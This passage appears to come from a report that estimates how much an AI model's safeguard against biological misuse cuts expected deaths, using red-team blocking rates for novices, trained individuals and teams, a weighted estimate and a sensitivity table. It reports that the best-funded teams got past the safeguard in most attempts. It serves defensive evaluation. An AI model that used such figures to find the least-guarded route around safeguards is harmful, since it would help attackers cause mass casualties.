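| Time for evading safeguards | 20 hours | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Budget | $1,000 | $30,000 | $1 million |
| Attempts blocked | 57 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| Blocking rate (95% interval) | 95% (86–99%) | 60% (43–75%) | 20% (3–56%) |
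| Share of expected deaths, central assumption | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share if teams cause most deaths | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Share if novices cause most deaths | 60% | 25% | 15% |

The central estimate is

cut in expected deaths = 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 47%

The pooled blocking rate is 75% because the red team made more attempts as novices than at any other tier. The central estimate assumes that blocked attackers give up and that no public jailbreak is available. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

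| Assumption | Range | Cut in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths caused by each tier | Mostly teams to mostly novices | 30–75% |
| Blocking rate for teams | 3–56% | 38–65% |
| Blocked attackers who get the same help elsewhere | Half to none | 24–47% |
| Blocking rate for trained individuals | 43–75% | 42–52% |
| Time during which a public jailbreak works for everyone | 10% to none | 42–47% |
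| Blocking rate for novices | 86–99% | 45–48% |

The result depends most on the assumed share of deaths at each tier. The range is wide but not unreasonably so, since the share of epidemics caused by PhDs in Righetti's model of biological attacks varies about as much, depending only on how many of them would try to cause one. The safeguard prevents about 6% of expected deaths if every assumption in the table takes its least favourable value, and 87% if every one takes its most favourable value.

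The sheet also helps a developer decide what to test next. More novice attempts would barely change the estimate. If the developer ran 40 team attempts instead of ten and still blocked 20%, the range for that row would narrow from 38–65% to 42–55%. Red-teaming cannot narrow the range in the first row, which depends on who attacks, how often they succeed and how many people they kill.
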